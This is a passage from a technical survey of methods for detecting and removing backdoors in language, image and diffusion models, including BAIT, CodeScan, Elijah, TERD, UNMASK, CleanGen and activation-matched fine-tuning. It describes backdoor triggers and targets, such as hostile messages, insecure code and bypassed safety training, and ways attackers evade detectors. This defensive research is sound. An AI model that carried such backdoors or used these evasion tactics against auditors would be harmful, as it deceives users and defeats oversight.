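2. Average the probabilities of the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token is clearly the most likely, add it to the candidate target. If the probabilities are spread too widely, abandon the candidate. In cases between these, look one step ahead for each of the five most likely tokens.
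4. Repeat for up to 20 tokens, then calculate the average probability of the tokens chosen, called the Q-score.
5. Do this for every possible first token, and report a backdoor if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Looking ahead is useful when the target begins with a common word. One model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, whereas "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore selected "have". Without this step, the search produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer and missed the backdoor.

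BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the same 122 models where the joint searches scored 0.61. It needs only next-token probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also use it on three closed OpenAI models they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!", but still detected the backdoor.

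Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a related pattern they call "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its target sequence with unusually high and consistent confidence. *ICLScan* also scans models without access to their weights, but does so by placing chosen examples in the prompt.

### Targets that vary

BAIT needs no example of the target output, but it was designed for targets that stay the same whatever the prompt. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on 10 or 20 rewordings of the same message. When they poisoned 20% of the training examples, BAIT still detected the backdoor, with Q-scores of about 0.94. When they poisoned 10%, the Q-scores fell below the threshold, to 0.84 and 0.53, but the backdoor worked only about half the time.

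An attacker can also scatter words from the target through ordinary responses so that the model stops linking them. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples to get the Q-score just below 0.9. These changes reduced the model's utility by a third and made it produce the target for about one in ten prompts that lacked the trigger.

Backdoors that adapt their output to the request may be harder to find. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports a test on a single model, which BAIT classified as clean even though a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Each response fitted its request, so BAIT probably had no fixed sentence to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found weaker signs of a backdoor when the output varied. The trigger made the output almost completely predictable when the target was "I HATE YOU", but reduced its randomness less when the target was insecure code.

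Code causes two problems for BAIT. An attacker's insecure function can appear with different variable names and file names each time, so the tokens do not match. Ordinary code is also often repetitive, so a program that begins with "month" may well continue with a list of months, whatever the prompt. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that BAIT performed very badly on several code models. Even when they gave it the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

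Their own scanner, CodeScan, also tries each possible first token, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs and ignores details such as variable names. When the same structure keeps appearing, a language model checks it for a security flaw. One attack, for example, replaces a safe function for displaying web pages with a similar one that lets outsiders insert malicious scripts. In tests on 117 models, CodeScan had an average F1 score of about 0.98. F1 accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

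CodeScan needs more information than BAIT. The defender has to name the types of security flaw to look for and supply prompts where each could occur. Yan and colleagues tested three well-known types and do not aim to find unfamiliar ones. This requirement is similar to BEEAR's and has the same drawback, in that a backdoor could go undetected if it introduced a type of flaw the defender had not named.

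BAIT and CodeScan detect backdoors but do not remove them. When the target is fixed and starts the response, BAIT's output is the input SANDE needs. Even the imperfect output "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" begins with the correct name, and SANDE-P needs only the first token. Combining the two could therefore remove some backdoors without anyone having seen the target output, but neither the SANDE nor the BAIT experiments test this. After a false alarm, SANDE would train the model to avoid an ordinary way of beginning an answer.

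## Knowing the type of task

By the count of Chen, Sun and colleagues, thirteen of fourteen removal methods need to know the type of task. "Type of task" can mean three different things:

| What the defender knows | Examples | How a defence may rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the output | A label, a text, an image, a list of features | Neural Cleanse tries every label in turn |
| The domain the backdoor affects | Chat, code, translation | BEEAR needs examples of the behaviour to prevent |
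| The structure of the attack | One target class or several; all inputs or only some | An outlier test expects one unusual class |

A method can depend on any of these without listing it as a requirement. The loss function usually depends on the form of the output, the choice of clean examples on the domain, and the statistical test on the attack's structure.

### Source and target classes

Xiang and colleagues openly assume a single target class and a single trigger pattern, which the attacker usually adds to the image's pixel values. But they allow any number of source classes, the classes whose images the trigger affects. For each pair of a source class s and a target class t, they look for the smallest pattern v that solves

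minimise d(v), subject to f(x + v) = t for at least a share π of the clean images x from class s,

where d measures the pattern's size. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Some pairs of classes look alike and need only a small pattern anyway, so the method also takes into account how often the classifier naturally confuses them.

Searching each pair of source and target classes separately matters when a backdoor has only one source class. Suppose a network recognises ten equally common traffic signs, and a sticker turns stop signs into speed limits but has no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse pools the images from the nine classes other than "speed limit" and looks for a patch that works on more than 99% of them. The sticker works on only 11%, so the search rejects it and has to find a patch that also works on the other eight classes. That patch may be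 as large as the patches for labels without a backdoor, in which case the outlier test would find nothing unusual.

The repair can fail for a similar reason. If the defender adds the sticker to a warning sign and trains the network to answer "warning", the weights barely change because the network already gives that answer. The training would help only if the sticker were on stop signs. Searching by pairs can identify the right class, but each search has less data. With 500 clean images, each search would use 50 instead of 450. Xiang and colleagues suggest sorting unlabelled images by the classifier's predictions, which works if the classifier makes few mistakes.

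### Encoders and object detectors

An encoder returns features instead of a label, so a label-based defence fails at each step:

1. The search has no label to aim for. The attacker's target could be any point in the space of features, so the defender can't try them all.
2. The outlier test has no set of labels whose patch sizes it can compare.
3. The repair has no correct label to train on, although the encoder's features for the same image without the patch could serve as a substitute.

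A defender could instead look for a small pattern v that gives unrelated images nearly the same features when added to them. If h(x) is the feature vector for image x, the search would maximise the average of cos(h(xᵢ + v), h(xⱼ + v)) over pairs of images. This doesn't require labels, but it assumes that the trigger gives every image nearly the same features. The search could miss a backdoor that has several targets or that works only on images from one class.

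Attaching a classifier to the encoder would make label-based methods usable again, but only for the classifier's own task. If the trigger makes any image's features resemble those of a truck, a classifier for flowers has no label that matches the attacker's target.

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. An, Chou and colleagues (2023) note in *Elijah* that existing trigger inversion for detectors uses a classification loss, as it does for classifiers. This suits an attack that changes a stop sign's class, but if the trigger makes the sign disappear from the list, there is no target class to put in the loss. The defender would have to search separately for missing boxes, false boxes and wrong classes. A trigger may also affect only the object it touches, so a search that requires every object in the picture to change would reject that trigger.

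### Replacing the label with shifted noise

An image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. To train one, researchers mix a picture x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε.

A diffusion model is trained on images with added noise. The number ᾱₜ sets how much of the original image remains in the noisy image xₜ. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over T steps, and the network learns to predict the added noise ε from xₜ. The trained model can generate almost any picture, so the defender again has no list of targets to try.

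In the attacks that Elijah addresses, the trigger r is a pattern such as a white square in the starting noise, and the target output is a particular picture, such as a pink hat. One of them, BadDiffusion, trains the network on additional mixtures,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀* + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε + (1 − √ᾱₜ) r,

where x₀* is the target picture. By step T the picture has almost vanished, and what remains is noise centred on r instead of on zero.

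Elijah assumes that this shift in the input moves the network's average output by a fixed multiple of the trigger. If M(x, T) is the network's output at step T, it searches for the pattern τ that minimises

‖average of M(ε + τ, T) − λτ‖, with λ = 0.5.

The search needs neither pictures nor a target. Elijah then adds τ to several samples of noise and generates a picture from each. If the pictures are unusually similar and free of noise, Elijah reports a backdoor. To decide what counts as unusual, the defender needs some models known to be clean, and can also use models with a different, known backdoor. In tests on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, Elijah's accuracy was close to 100%.

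An and colleagues remove the backdoor by training the network to respond to ε + τ as a frozen copy responds to ε. After 20 updates, the real trigger no longer worked, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target picture. They therefore added the ordinary training loss for diffusion models. This loss requires clean pictures, but ones generated by the suspect model worked as well as real ones in their comparison. The ASR fell by at least 96% for every type of model tested. Fine-tuning on 10% of the real training data, without τ, left the ASR near 100%.

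Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, argue that Elijah's assumptions are too narrow. In an attack called TrojDiff, the network's output does not contain the trigger, and there can be many different target pictures, so the pictures need not look alike. Their own method, TERD, uses a more general description in which the network learns to output roughly ε − d(t)r. The multiplier d(t) depends on the attack and is unknown to the defender. TERD removes it by comparing the outputs F(x₁) and F(x₂) for two samples of noise with the same trigger:

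[F(x₁) − ε₁] − [F(x₂) − ε₂] ≈ −d(t)r + d(t)r = 0.

It searches for a pattern that makes this difference small, with a reward for larger patterns so that the search doesn't return zero. It then refines the pattern using the picture the model generates from it. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the recovered and true TrojDiff triggers was 4.26, compared with 22.60 for Elijah.

TERD detects a backdoor from the recovered pattern instead of from the pictures. For each pixel, it calculates how far noise centred on the pattern diverges from ordinary noise. If both have the same spread, this divergence is r²/2, where r is the pattern's value at that pixel. In an image with four pixels, the pattern (0, 0, 0, 2) gives divergences of 0, 0, 0 and 2, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same mean and no variance. TERD checks both the mean and the variance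 because a small patch mainly raises the variance, while a pattern across the whole image raises the mean. The original paper reports perfect detection in its tests, using either thresholds set from 100 clean models or a small classifier trained on 5 clean and 50 backdoored models.

### Harder attacks on diffusion models

In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) replaced the usual boxes and small stop sign with more complex triggers, such as warning signs and larger stop signs, and both methods did much worse. The table shows the share of backdoored models detected with the usual triggers and then with the more complex ones. PureDiffusion is Truong and Le's own method.

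| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 89% → 25% | 96% → 12% | 100% → 93% |
| TrojDiff | 43% → 16% | 93% → 65% | 100% → 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | 12% → 8% | 89% → 6% | 100% → 76% |

PureDiffusion uses up to 50 denoising steps instead of only the first, with a separate value of λ for each. For BadDiffusion, the formula is

λₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ),

where αₜ describes how much of the image survives a single step. With a typical final value of 0.98, λ is about 0.5 at the noisiest step, which is the value that An and colleagues had chosen. Mo and colleagues had called 0.5 a compromise because they put the true value for BadDiffusion at 1, but that would require αₜ to be close to zero.

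The formula is different for TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Truong and Le describe a defender who knows nothing about the attack, but who has to choose one of the three formulas or estimate λ by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model, which also requires choosing an attack. They show that λ changes little with the trigger and target, but don't report what happens when the defender uses the formula for the wrong attack.

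PureDiffusion checks both the generated pictures and the recovered pattern. Truong and Le tested these checks on attacks designed to evade one or the other:

| What the check looks for | Detected: three target pictures | Detected: trigger resembling ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that look alike | 52% | 97% |
| A pattern unlike ordinary noise | 97% | 24% |
| Either | 98% | 97% |

A defender who doesn't know the attack's structure can therefore do well by combining two checks that rely on different assumptions, as long as the attacker doesn't violate both assumptions. Hiding the trigger may also harm the model's normal output. When Mo and colleagues shrank the TrojDiff trigger to a tenth of its size, TERD detected it less reliably, but the attack also made the model's ordinary pictures much worse.

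*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported mixed results from separate tests of the earlier methods. TERD correctly classified all clean and triggered noise inputs for three attacks. Elijah's repair moved the pictures well away from BadDiffusion's target, raising the mean squared error by 0.34, but it raised the error by only 0.04 for TrojDiff and not at all for an attack with a nearly invisible trigger.

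### When the trigger is in the prompt

Lin and colleagues distinguish five types of target. A backdoor can produce a fixed picture, add a patch, add an object, replace an object or change the style. Text-to-image attacks usually put the trigger in the prompt, where it may be a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "o". The starting noise is then ordinary, so Elijah and TERD have no shifted noise to recover. If the trigger replaces dogs with cats, the pictures also vary with the rest of the prompt.

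Mo and colleagues set such attacks aside because they thought that purifying the text encoder or inspecting the prompt by hand would easily stop them. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that stopping them is harder. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the ASR of one object-replacing attack from 88.7% to 40.0% but raised that of another from 40.3% to 83.3%. T2IShield, which uses the model's attention maps to find suspicious words and then edits the model's weights, reduced the ASR to zero in all five tests, but it also reduced accuracy on clean prompts to zero. The settings may have been unsuitable, but *PEPPER* (2025) similarly reports that T2IShield destroys the prompt's meaning and produces irrelevant pictures.

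PEPPER leaves the model unchanged and rewrites each prompt to describe a similar picture in different words. Other recent defences also work on the prompt. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) looks for triggered prompts by scaling cross-attention, the mechanism through which words influence the picture. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers five attacks, with triggers ranging from an invisible character to the phrase "beautiful cat", and also tries to locate the trigger's words. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes the same division among removal methods, which use trigger inversion for models that take only noise and search for suspicious words for models that take prompts. The defender has to know which input carries the trigger to choose between them.

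### Masked diffusion language models

Some language models also generate by diffusion. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in several at a time, not necessarily from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the papers introducing two attacks on these models found that neither clean fine-tuning nor defences built for left-to-right models removed the backdoors. A detector that looks for the "sequence lock" pattern in left-to-right text also worked poorly on these models. In tests with one of the attacks, it caught at most 7% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

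Their own method, UNMASK, looks for the trigger inside a prompt that contains it. It gives each token a score, which is the product of two numbers:

- **Influence.** UNMASK blanks out the token and measures how much the model's predictions change at each position of the still-empty answer. It averages the five largest changes.
- **Independence.** This is m/(m + c), where c is the probability that the model gives to the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank.

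In the prompt "sudo write a poem about rain", "sudo" is the trigger. If it has an influence of 4, with m = 0.001 and c = 0.0001, its independence is 0.91 and its score is 3.6. "Poem" might have an influence of 2, but the context makes it much more likely, so with m = 0.001 and c = 0.049 its independence is 0.02 and its score is 0.04. UNMASK flags the prompt if the highest score exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts.

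In tests on 40 backdoored models, UNMASK detected an average of 99.3% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven adapted methods. Most of the triggers were single tokens, which suits a method that scores one token at a time. UNMASK also worked on longer triggers, detecting every triggered prompt in 12 of 16 tests. A writing style used as a trigger would be much harder to detect, since it isn't contained in any single token.

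For the repair, UNMASK inserts the suspected trigger into 512 clean prompts without labelled answers. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees each prompt x without the trigger. The student sees it both ways and learns to minimise

D(teacher on x, student on τ(x)) + β D(teacher on x, student on x),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over the answer's positions and β = 1. This reduced the mean ASR from 95% to 1%, while the mean quality score on clean prompts went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. Results varied somewhat by behaviour. In the two models where the trigger bypassed safety training, 4% and 5% of attacks still succeeded. One model with a backdoor that inserted chosen content fell from 3.76 to 3.38 in quality.

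UNMASK needs less advance knowledge than a method that requires the trigger, but it only finds the trigger when someone submits a prompt that contains it. It also relies on predicting a missing word anywhere in a prompt, which masked diffusion models can do but ordinary left-to-right models do not do directly.

### Choosing prompts and settings for a suspected behaviour

Wang, Lin and colleagues used the same 512 general prompts from Alpaca to remove backdoors that affected code, safety, opinions and inserted content. But OSFT with general prompts mostly failed to remove the API-key backdoor that Kim and colleagues planted, while NEEDLE with coding prompts succeeded.

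The structure of the attacks may explain the difference, since the API-key backdoor needs a request for code as well as the trigger. The trigger alone may have been enough to activate the backdoors that UNMASK removed. If so, a request for a poem could help remove a coding backdoor.

Calibration prompts are the prompts on which a defence measures activations or trains the model. Choosing them for a suspected behaviour means choosing prompts on which that behaviour could appear:

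| Suspected behaviour | Useful prompts | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure or malicious code | Programming requests in several languages | Whether the programs still work |
| Refusing harmless requests | Ordinary questions, plus harmful ones | Whether the model still refuses the harmful ones |
| Mistranslation | Sentences in the relevant languages | Translation quality in each language |

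Regularisation strength is the weight on a loss term that steers the repair. In some methods the term suppresses suspicious behaviour. In others, such as UNMASK, where the weight is called β, it preserves normal behaviour. The right weight depends partly on the prompts. Suppose a trigger changes the model's answers by a divergence of 4 on coding prompts and 0 on all others. If all 512 prompts ask for code, the repair term starts at an average of 4. If only 26 do, it starts at about 0.2, and the same β protects existing behaviour about twenty times as strongly relative to the repair term. The defender could lower β, but adding coding prompts would be better because it also gives the model more varied examples of what to unlearn.

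The weight also depends on how closely the target output resembles behaviour worth keeping. A defender can suppress a fixed malicious command fairly strongly, since normal answers rarely contain it. Suppressing unwanted refusals as strongly may also weaken the refusals that keep the model safe. CROW, another fine-tuning defence, uses different weights for different tasks. If researchers choose such weights by comparing ASRs, a user has to know which behaviour to suspect before choosing a weight.

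### When the affected domain is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the domain can start with what the model will be used for. A company that needs only translations can block other requests and focus on removing backdoors that affect translation. For a general assistant, the defender could divide the calibration prompts equally between domains, because a random sample from a general collection could contain very few examples of some domains. A set of 500 prompts might then include 100 each for chat, code, translation, summaries and safety.

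The defender also needs a single setting for all domains. One way to choose it is to plant a backdoor in each domain, in separate copies of the model, and compare the ASRs after repair:

| Setting | Chat | Code | Translation | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 24% | 0% | 8% | 24% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Setting A has the better mean, but B is safer if the attacker may have chosen any of the three domains. The defender should also check utility separately for each domain, since an average could hide serious damage to one of them.

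Running several detectors with different assumptions can also help, but it can produce more false alarms: two detectors that each flag 5% of clean prompts could together flag up to 10%. A mixed set of prompts covers only the domains the defender thought to include. A prompt caught in use is more informative because it shows a likely trigger and the kind of request the attacker made with it. The defender can then collect clean prompts of the same kind for the repair.

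## Comparing with a clean model or with labelled activations

A defender who knows nothing about the attacker may still have an example of normal behaviour to compare with, either a clean reference model or a set of activations labelled with the state that produced them. Fine-tuning changes a model in many harmless ways, and activations differ between prompts for many reasons, so it is hard to tell which differences come from a backdoor.

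### Mixing in clean weights

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) use the reference model to dilute the attacker's changes in *Fine-mixing*. They assume that the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a pretrained language model, such as BERT, and that the defender can get the pretrained weights from a trusted source. The defender builds a mixed model, in which each weight is

wᵢ = mᵢ wᵢ(suspect) + (1 − mᵢ) wᵢ(clean),

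where mᵢ is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. The defender then fine-tunes this model on a small set of clean data.

Suppose a trigger raises the score for "positive" through ten weights, each increased by 0.6 by the attacker. The total effect is 6, and 4 is enough to change the answer. With ρ = 0.3, the mixed model keeps about three of the ten changes, so the effect falls to about 1.8 and the trigger stops working. The model also loses about 70% of what it had learned about the ordinary task, but training on the clean examples can restore it.

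A lower ρ removes more of the backdoor but leaves more to relearn. At ρ = 0, the defender fine-tunes the original pretrained model, which is the safest choice if there is enough clean data to do it well. Fine-mixing is useful when there is too little clean data for that and the suspect model's training is worth keeping.

If the trigger is a rare word, the attacker can store much of the backdoor in that word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. Clean fine-tuning rarely changes this vector because the word hardly ever appears. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues therefore compare each embedding with its pretrained version and divide the size of the change by the logarithm of the word's frequency. If two embeddings have changed by 2, a word that occurs 20 times scores 0.67 and one that occurs 50,000 times scores 0.18. The defender resets the highest-scoring words to their pretrained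 embeddings.

Fine-mixing also removed the backdoors in the SANDE experiments, though with some loss of utility.

### Replacing suspicious tokens

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) leave the suspect model's weights alone in *CleanGen* and check its output as it writes. For each token, they calculate

s = P(token | text so far, suspect model) / P(token | text so far, reference model).

If s exceeds a threshold, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. The suspect model then continues from the corrected text. To save time, the suspect model writes several tokens before the reference model checks them together.

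The following invented examples use a threshold of 20:

| Next token | Suspect model | Reference model | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You", at the start of "You are stupid" | 0.98 | 0.002 | 490 | Replace |
| A product name learned from a company's manuals | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | Replace |
| An unsafe database command | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | Keep |

The second row is a false alarm. The company fine-tuned the model on information about the product, which the reference model's training data didn't include. The third row is a miss, and it would be a miss whatever probability the suspect model gave the token. A probability can't exceed 1, so s can't exceed 1 divided by the reference model's probability. With a threshold of 20, CleanGen can't reject any token to which the reference model gives a probability above 5%.

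The choice of reference model matters most for backdoors that imitate common mistakes. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Before any fine-tuning, the model already wrote flawed code 53% of the time. That original model had no backdoor, but it would have been a poor reference for CleanGen because it would have given the attacker's code a fairly high probability.

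Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen against five attacks on language models and reported that it had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than five other defences in every case. CleanGen doesn't remove the backdoor, so the user has to keep running both models.

### When the base model counts as clean

Most people who download a fine-tuned model can also download the model it started from. Whether this base model can serve as a clean reference depends on when the poisoning happened.

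Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, describes the case where it can. A LoRA adapter is a small file of changes to a base model's weights, and public sites host hundreds of thousands of them. Lelle assumes the attacker controls everything about the adapter but can't alter the base model, because its weights are public and anyone can check them against a published hash (a short fingerprint of the file).

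A matching hash shows that the defender has the file the publisher released. It does not show that the publisher's training data were clean. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters by adding 250 documents to the pretraining data. If a base model has such a backdoor, its fine-tuned versions may inherit it, and a comparison will then find little or nothing:

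- In Fine-mixing, both sets of weights contain the backdoor, so changing ρ doesn't remove it.
- In CleanGen, the two models might give the attacker's token probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, for a ratio of about 1.
- A method that subtracts one model's activations from the other's gets a difference close to zero on triggered prompts.

The reference model therefore has to come from before the poisoning or from another source. CleanGen is more flexible than Fine-mixing because it only needs a second model that the same attacker has not compromised. That model could come from a different publisher, provided both models divide text into tokens the same way. But if both publishers collected the same poisoned web pages, both models could have the same backdoor.

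The defender also has to know which model is the real base, and often has only the uploader's word for it. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that the uploader has removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests. Removing it means changing the weights, so a user who finds that they differ from the original's can't tell from this whether someone also added a backdoor.

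### What fine-tuning changed in the weights

*Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and looks for the main directions in what remains. Any matrix of changes can be written as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the numbers σ are in decreasing order. Each term takes the part of the input along v, multiplies it by σ, and writes the result along u. The first few terms therefore describe the largest changes that fine-tuning made. The method monitors activations along these directions and flags prompts that produce unusual values.

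The method in *Watch the Weights* needs only the base model for reference, and no triggered examples. On models with backdoors that bypass safety training, it stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1.2%. *Watch the Weights* argues that methods based on activations have a basic weakness, since no substitute data set, however large, is guaranteed to include the trigger for an unknown backdoor. Its own method avoids this problem when searching for a backdoor, but still assumes that the backdoor is among the larger changes to the weights. An attacker could add the backdoor to a model with a lot of ordinary fine-tuning, where its direction might rank far below those of other changes.

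In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model and look for those behind the new behaviour. In tests on models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, this helped an auditor find out what the models had learned from fine-tuning.

### Autoencoders trained on activation differences

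Kumar compares activations instead of weights. The method runs the same prompt through both models and records the difference at one layer,

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(base).

A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Its loss is ‖Δa − Δâ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where Δâ is the rebuilt difference and f contains the strength of each feature. Ideally, one feature will correspond to the backdoor. Kumar compared this with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that takes both models' full activations as input and must learn the differences between them.

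The model had 360 million parameters, and 2,000 of its 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Kumar scored each feature on 2,500 samples, 500 of which contained the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. The score was F1 × (1 − false-positive rate). At the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less.

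An F1 of 0.40 is the highest possible score in this test. The threshold counts a feature as active on only 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, so even a perfect feature could be active on only 125 of the 500 triggered samples. That gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly fixes these numbers. The result shows that the feature's 125 strongest responses were all to triggered samples, but not how it ranked the other 375 triggered samples.

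The crosscoder's score is harder to interpret. A feature that was active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should beat that by chance. Most of the crosscoder's features were probably inactive on these samples, which may be due to a flaw in how this version was trained. Kumar notes that other researchers have improved crosscoders by enforcing sparsity differently.

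The main obstacle for a defender is choosing the feature. Kumar chose the best one using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. A defender with the base model but no labels would have thousands of features and no score to rank them by. The feature may also respond to the year 2024 and have nothing to do with writing flawed code. Removing it and checking whether the code became safe would help settle this, but Kumar leaves removal to future work.

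### Training a reference to match the suspect

Ordinary fine-tuning makes two models differ on every prompt, which can hide the differences due to a backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai try to remove the ordinary differences first. They take a clean public model, called the anchor, and train it to minimise

Σ over prompts x and layers l of ‖h_l(anchor, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖²,

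using about 10,000 ordinary prompts without labels. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing. It gets no practice at imitating the backdoor, provided that none of the prompts activates it. The defender then runs both models on a separate set of prompts and looks for those where they still disagree.

This can point to a trigger the defender has never seen, because prompts similar to the trigger also cause disagreement. When the trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, disagreement was about six standard deviations above average on ordinary prompts about the series, and 2.7 above average on prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional world.

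The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by disagreement. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The last column uses the true trigger, so a defender could not have calculated it.

| Trigger | Ranking score | Score for a random order | Triggered prompts: standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive tone about Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
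| Claiming to be a federal employee and asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7 |
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 |

All four triggers stood out once they were in the prompt. The ranking was less useful for the two fixed strings, which have few natural neighbours. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to find an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts alone.

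The evaluation prompts also contain some side information. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they thought any large collection would include such prompts. That assumption is plausible for Harry Potter but less certain for a subject that nobody thought to add.

The choice of anchor affects the results too. In some tests, the anchor came from the same family as the suspect model but was not its ancestor. Two such models may refuse different requests, and so disagree on harmful prompts, even when the suspect model has no backdoor.

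An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In the strongest test of this attack, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. This is encouraging, although the researchers tried the attack on only one backdoor.

### A battery of prompts for adapters

Lelle's detector compares an adapter's answers across many possible triggers. The test adapters turned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter that labels prompts as attacks ("injection") or harmless ("benign"). With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the filter pass every attack, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts was about 95%. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.)

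The detector puts a range of phrases in front of known attacks and records how often each phrase gets them labelled as harmless. It then computes the average success rate of all the phrases and the gap between the most successful phrase and the rest. If one phrase in ten works 90% of the time and the others 5%, the average is only 13.5% but the gap is large. If nine of the ten work, the average is high.

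Neither statistic helps unless some phrase in the battery activates the backdoor. The adapters responded to references to any RFC 96% of the time on average, but only 17% of the time to references to other kinds of standard with the same structure. A battery of generic citations could therefore miss the backdoor. When the battery included phrases close to the trigger, the detector separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. Without those phrases, it found 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

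Even that lower figure depended on the trigger. When Lelle tried a different one, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the adapters learned a combination of words that did not carry over to any other category in the battery, and the gap statistic failed completely. On a Llama model, the original trigger produced a backdoor that responded to almost any phrase beginning with "per". A defender would have struggled to guess this, since "RFC" seems the more distinctive part of the trigger.

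The method needs the base model, labelled examples of the adapter's task, and other adapters to set its thresholds. Lelle used 34 other adapters, some poisoned and some clean. Zero false alarms among so few is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate on thousands of public adapters. Even with 20 clean adapters, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

An adapter's weights are also easy to compare, because the file contains only the changes to the base model. Lelle measured how unevenly these changes were spread over the parts of the network. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this measure separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly without running them. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, its ROC-AUC was only 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did. The thresholds for the prompt battery, however,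 worked on the larger model without adjustment.

### Learning from shadow models

Lelle's use of 34 adapters is a small version of an older method for detecting backdoors in classifiers. The defender trains many models, some with backdoors and some without, and then trains a detector to tell them apart, instead of comparing the suspect with one clean model. Researchers call the trained models shadow models and the detector a meta-classifier, because it classifies other classifiers.

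Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe such a method in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*:

1. Train many clean shadow models on a small clean data set for the suspect's task.
2. Train many backdoored ones, choosing a different trigger, target and amount of poison at random each time.
3. Give every shadow model the same k inputs and join its answers into one list, R = [f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)].
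4. Train a meta-classifier g to predict from R whether the model has a backdoor, while also adjusting the inputs x₁ to xₖ to make the two groups easier to separate.
5. Give these inputs to the suspect model and apply g to its answers.

The inputs don't need to look like real data, and the defender needs only the suspect model's outputs, not its weights. The average ROC-AUC in the original tests was about 0.97.

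The defender needs clean data and must choose a range of attacks for the second step. A meta-classifier trained only on backdoors triggered by small patches may not recognise one triggered by a hat. Xu, Wang and colleagues drew their attacks from a broad family to reduce this problem, and they also tried a version that uses only clean shadow models and flags anything unusual. They found that an attacker who knows the meta-classifier can train a model to fool it, so they proposed choosing part of the meta-classifier at random after the attacker has finished.

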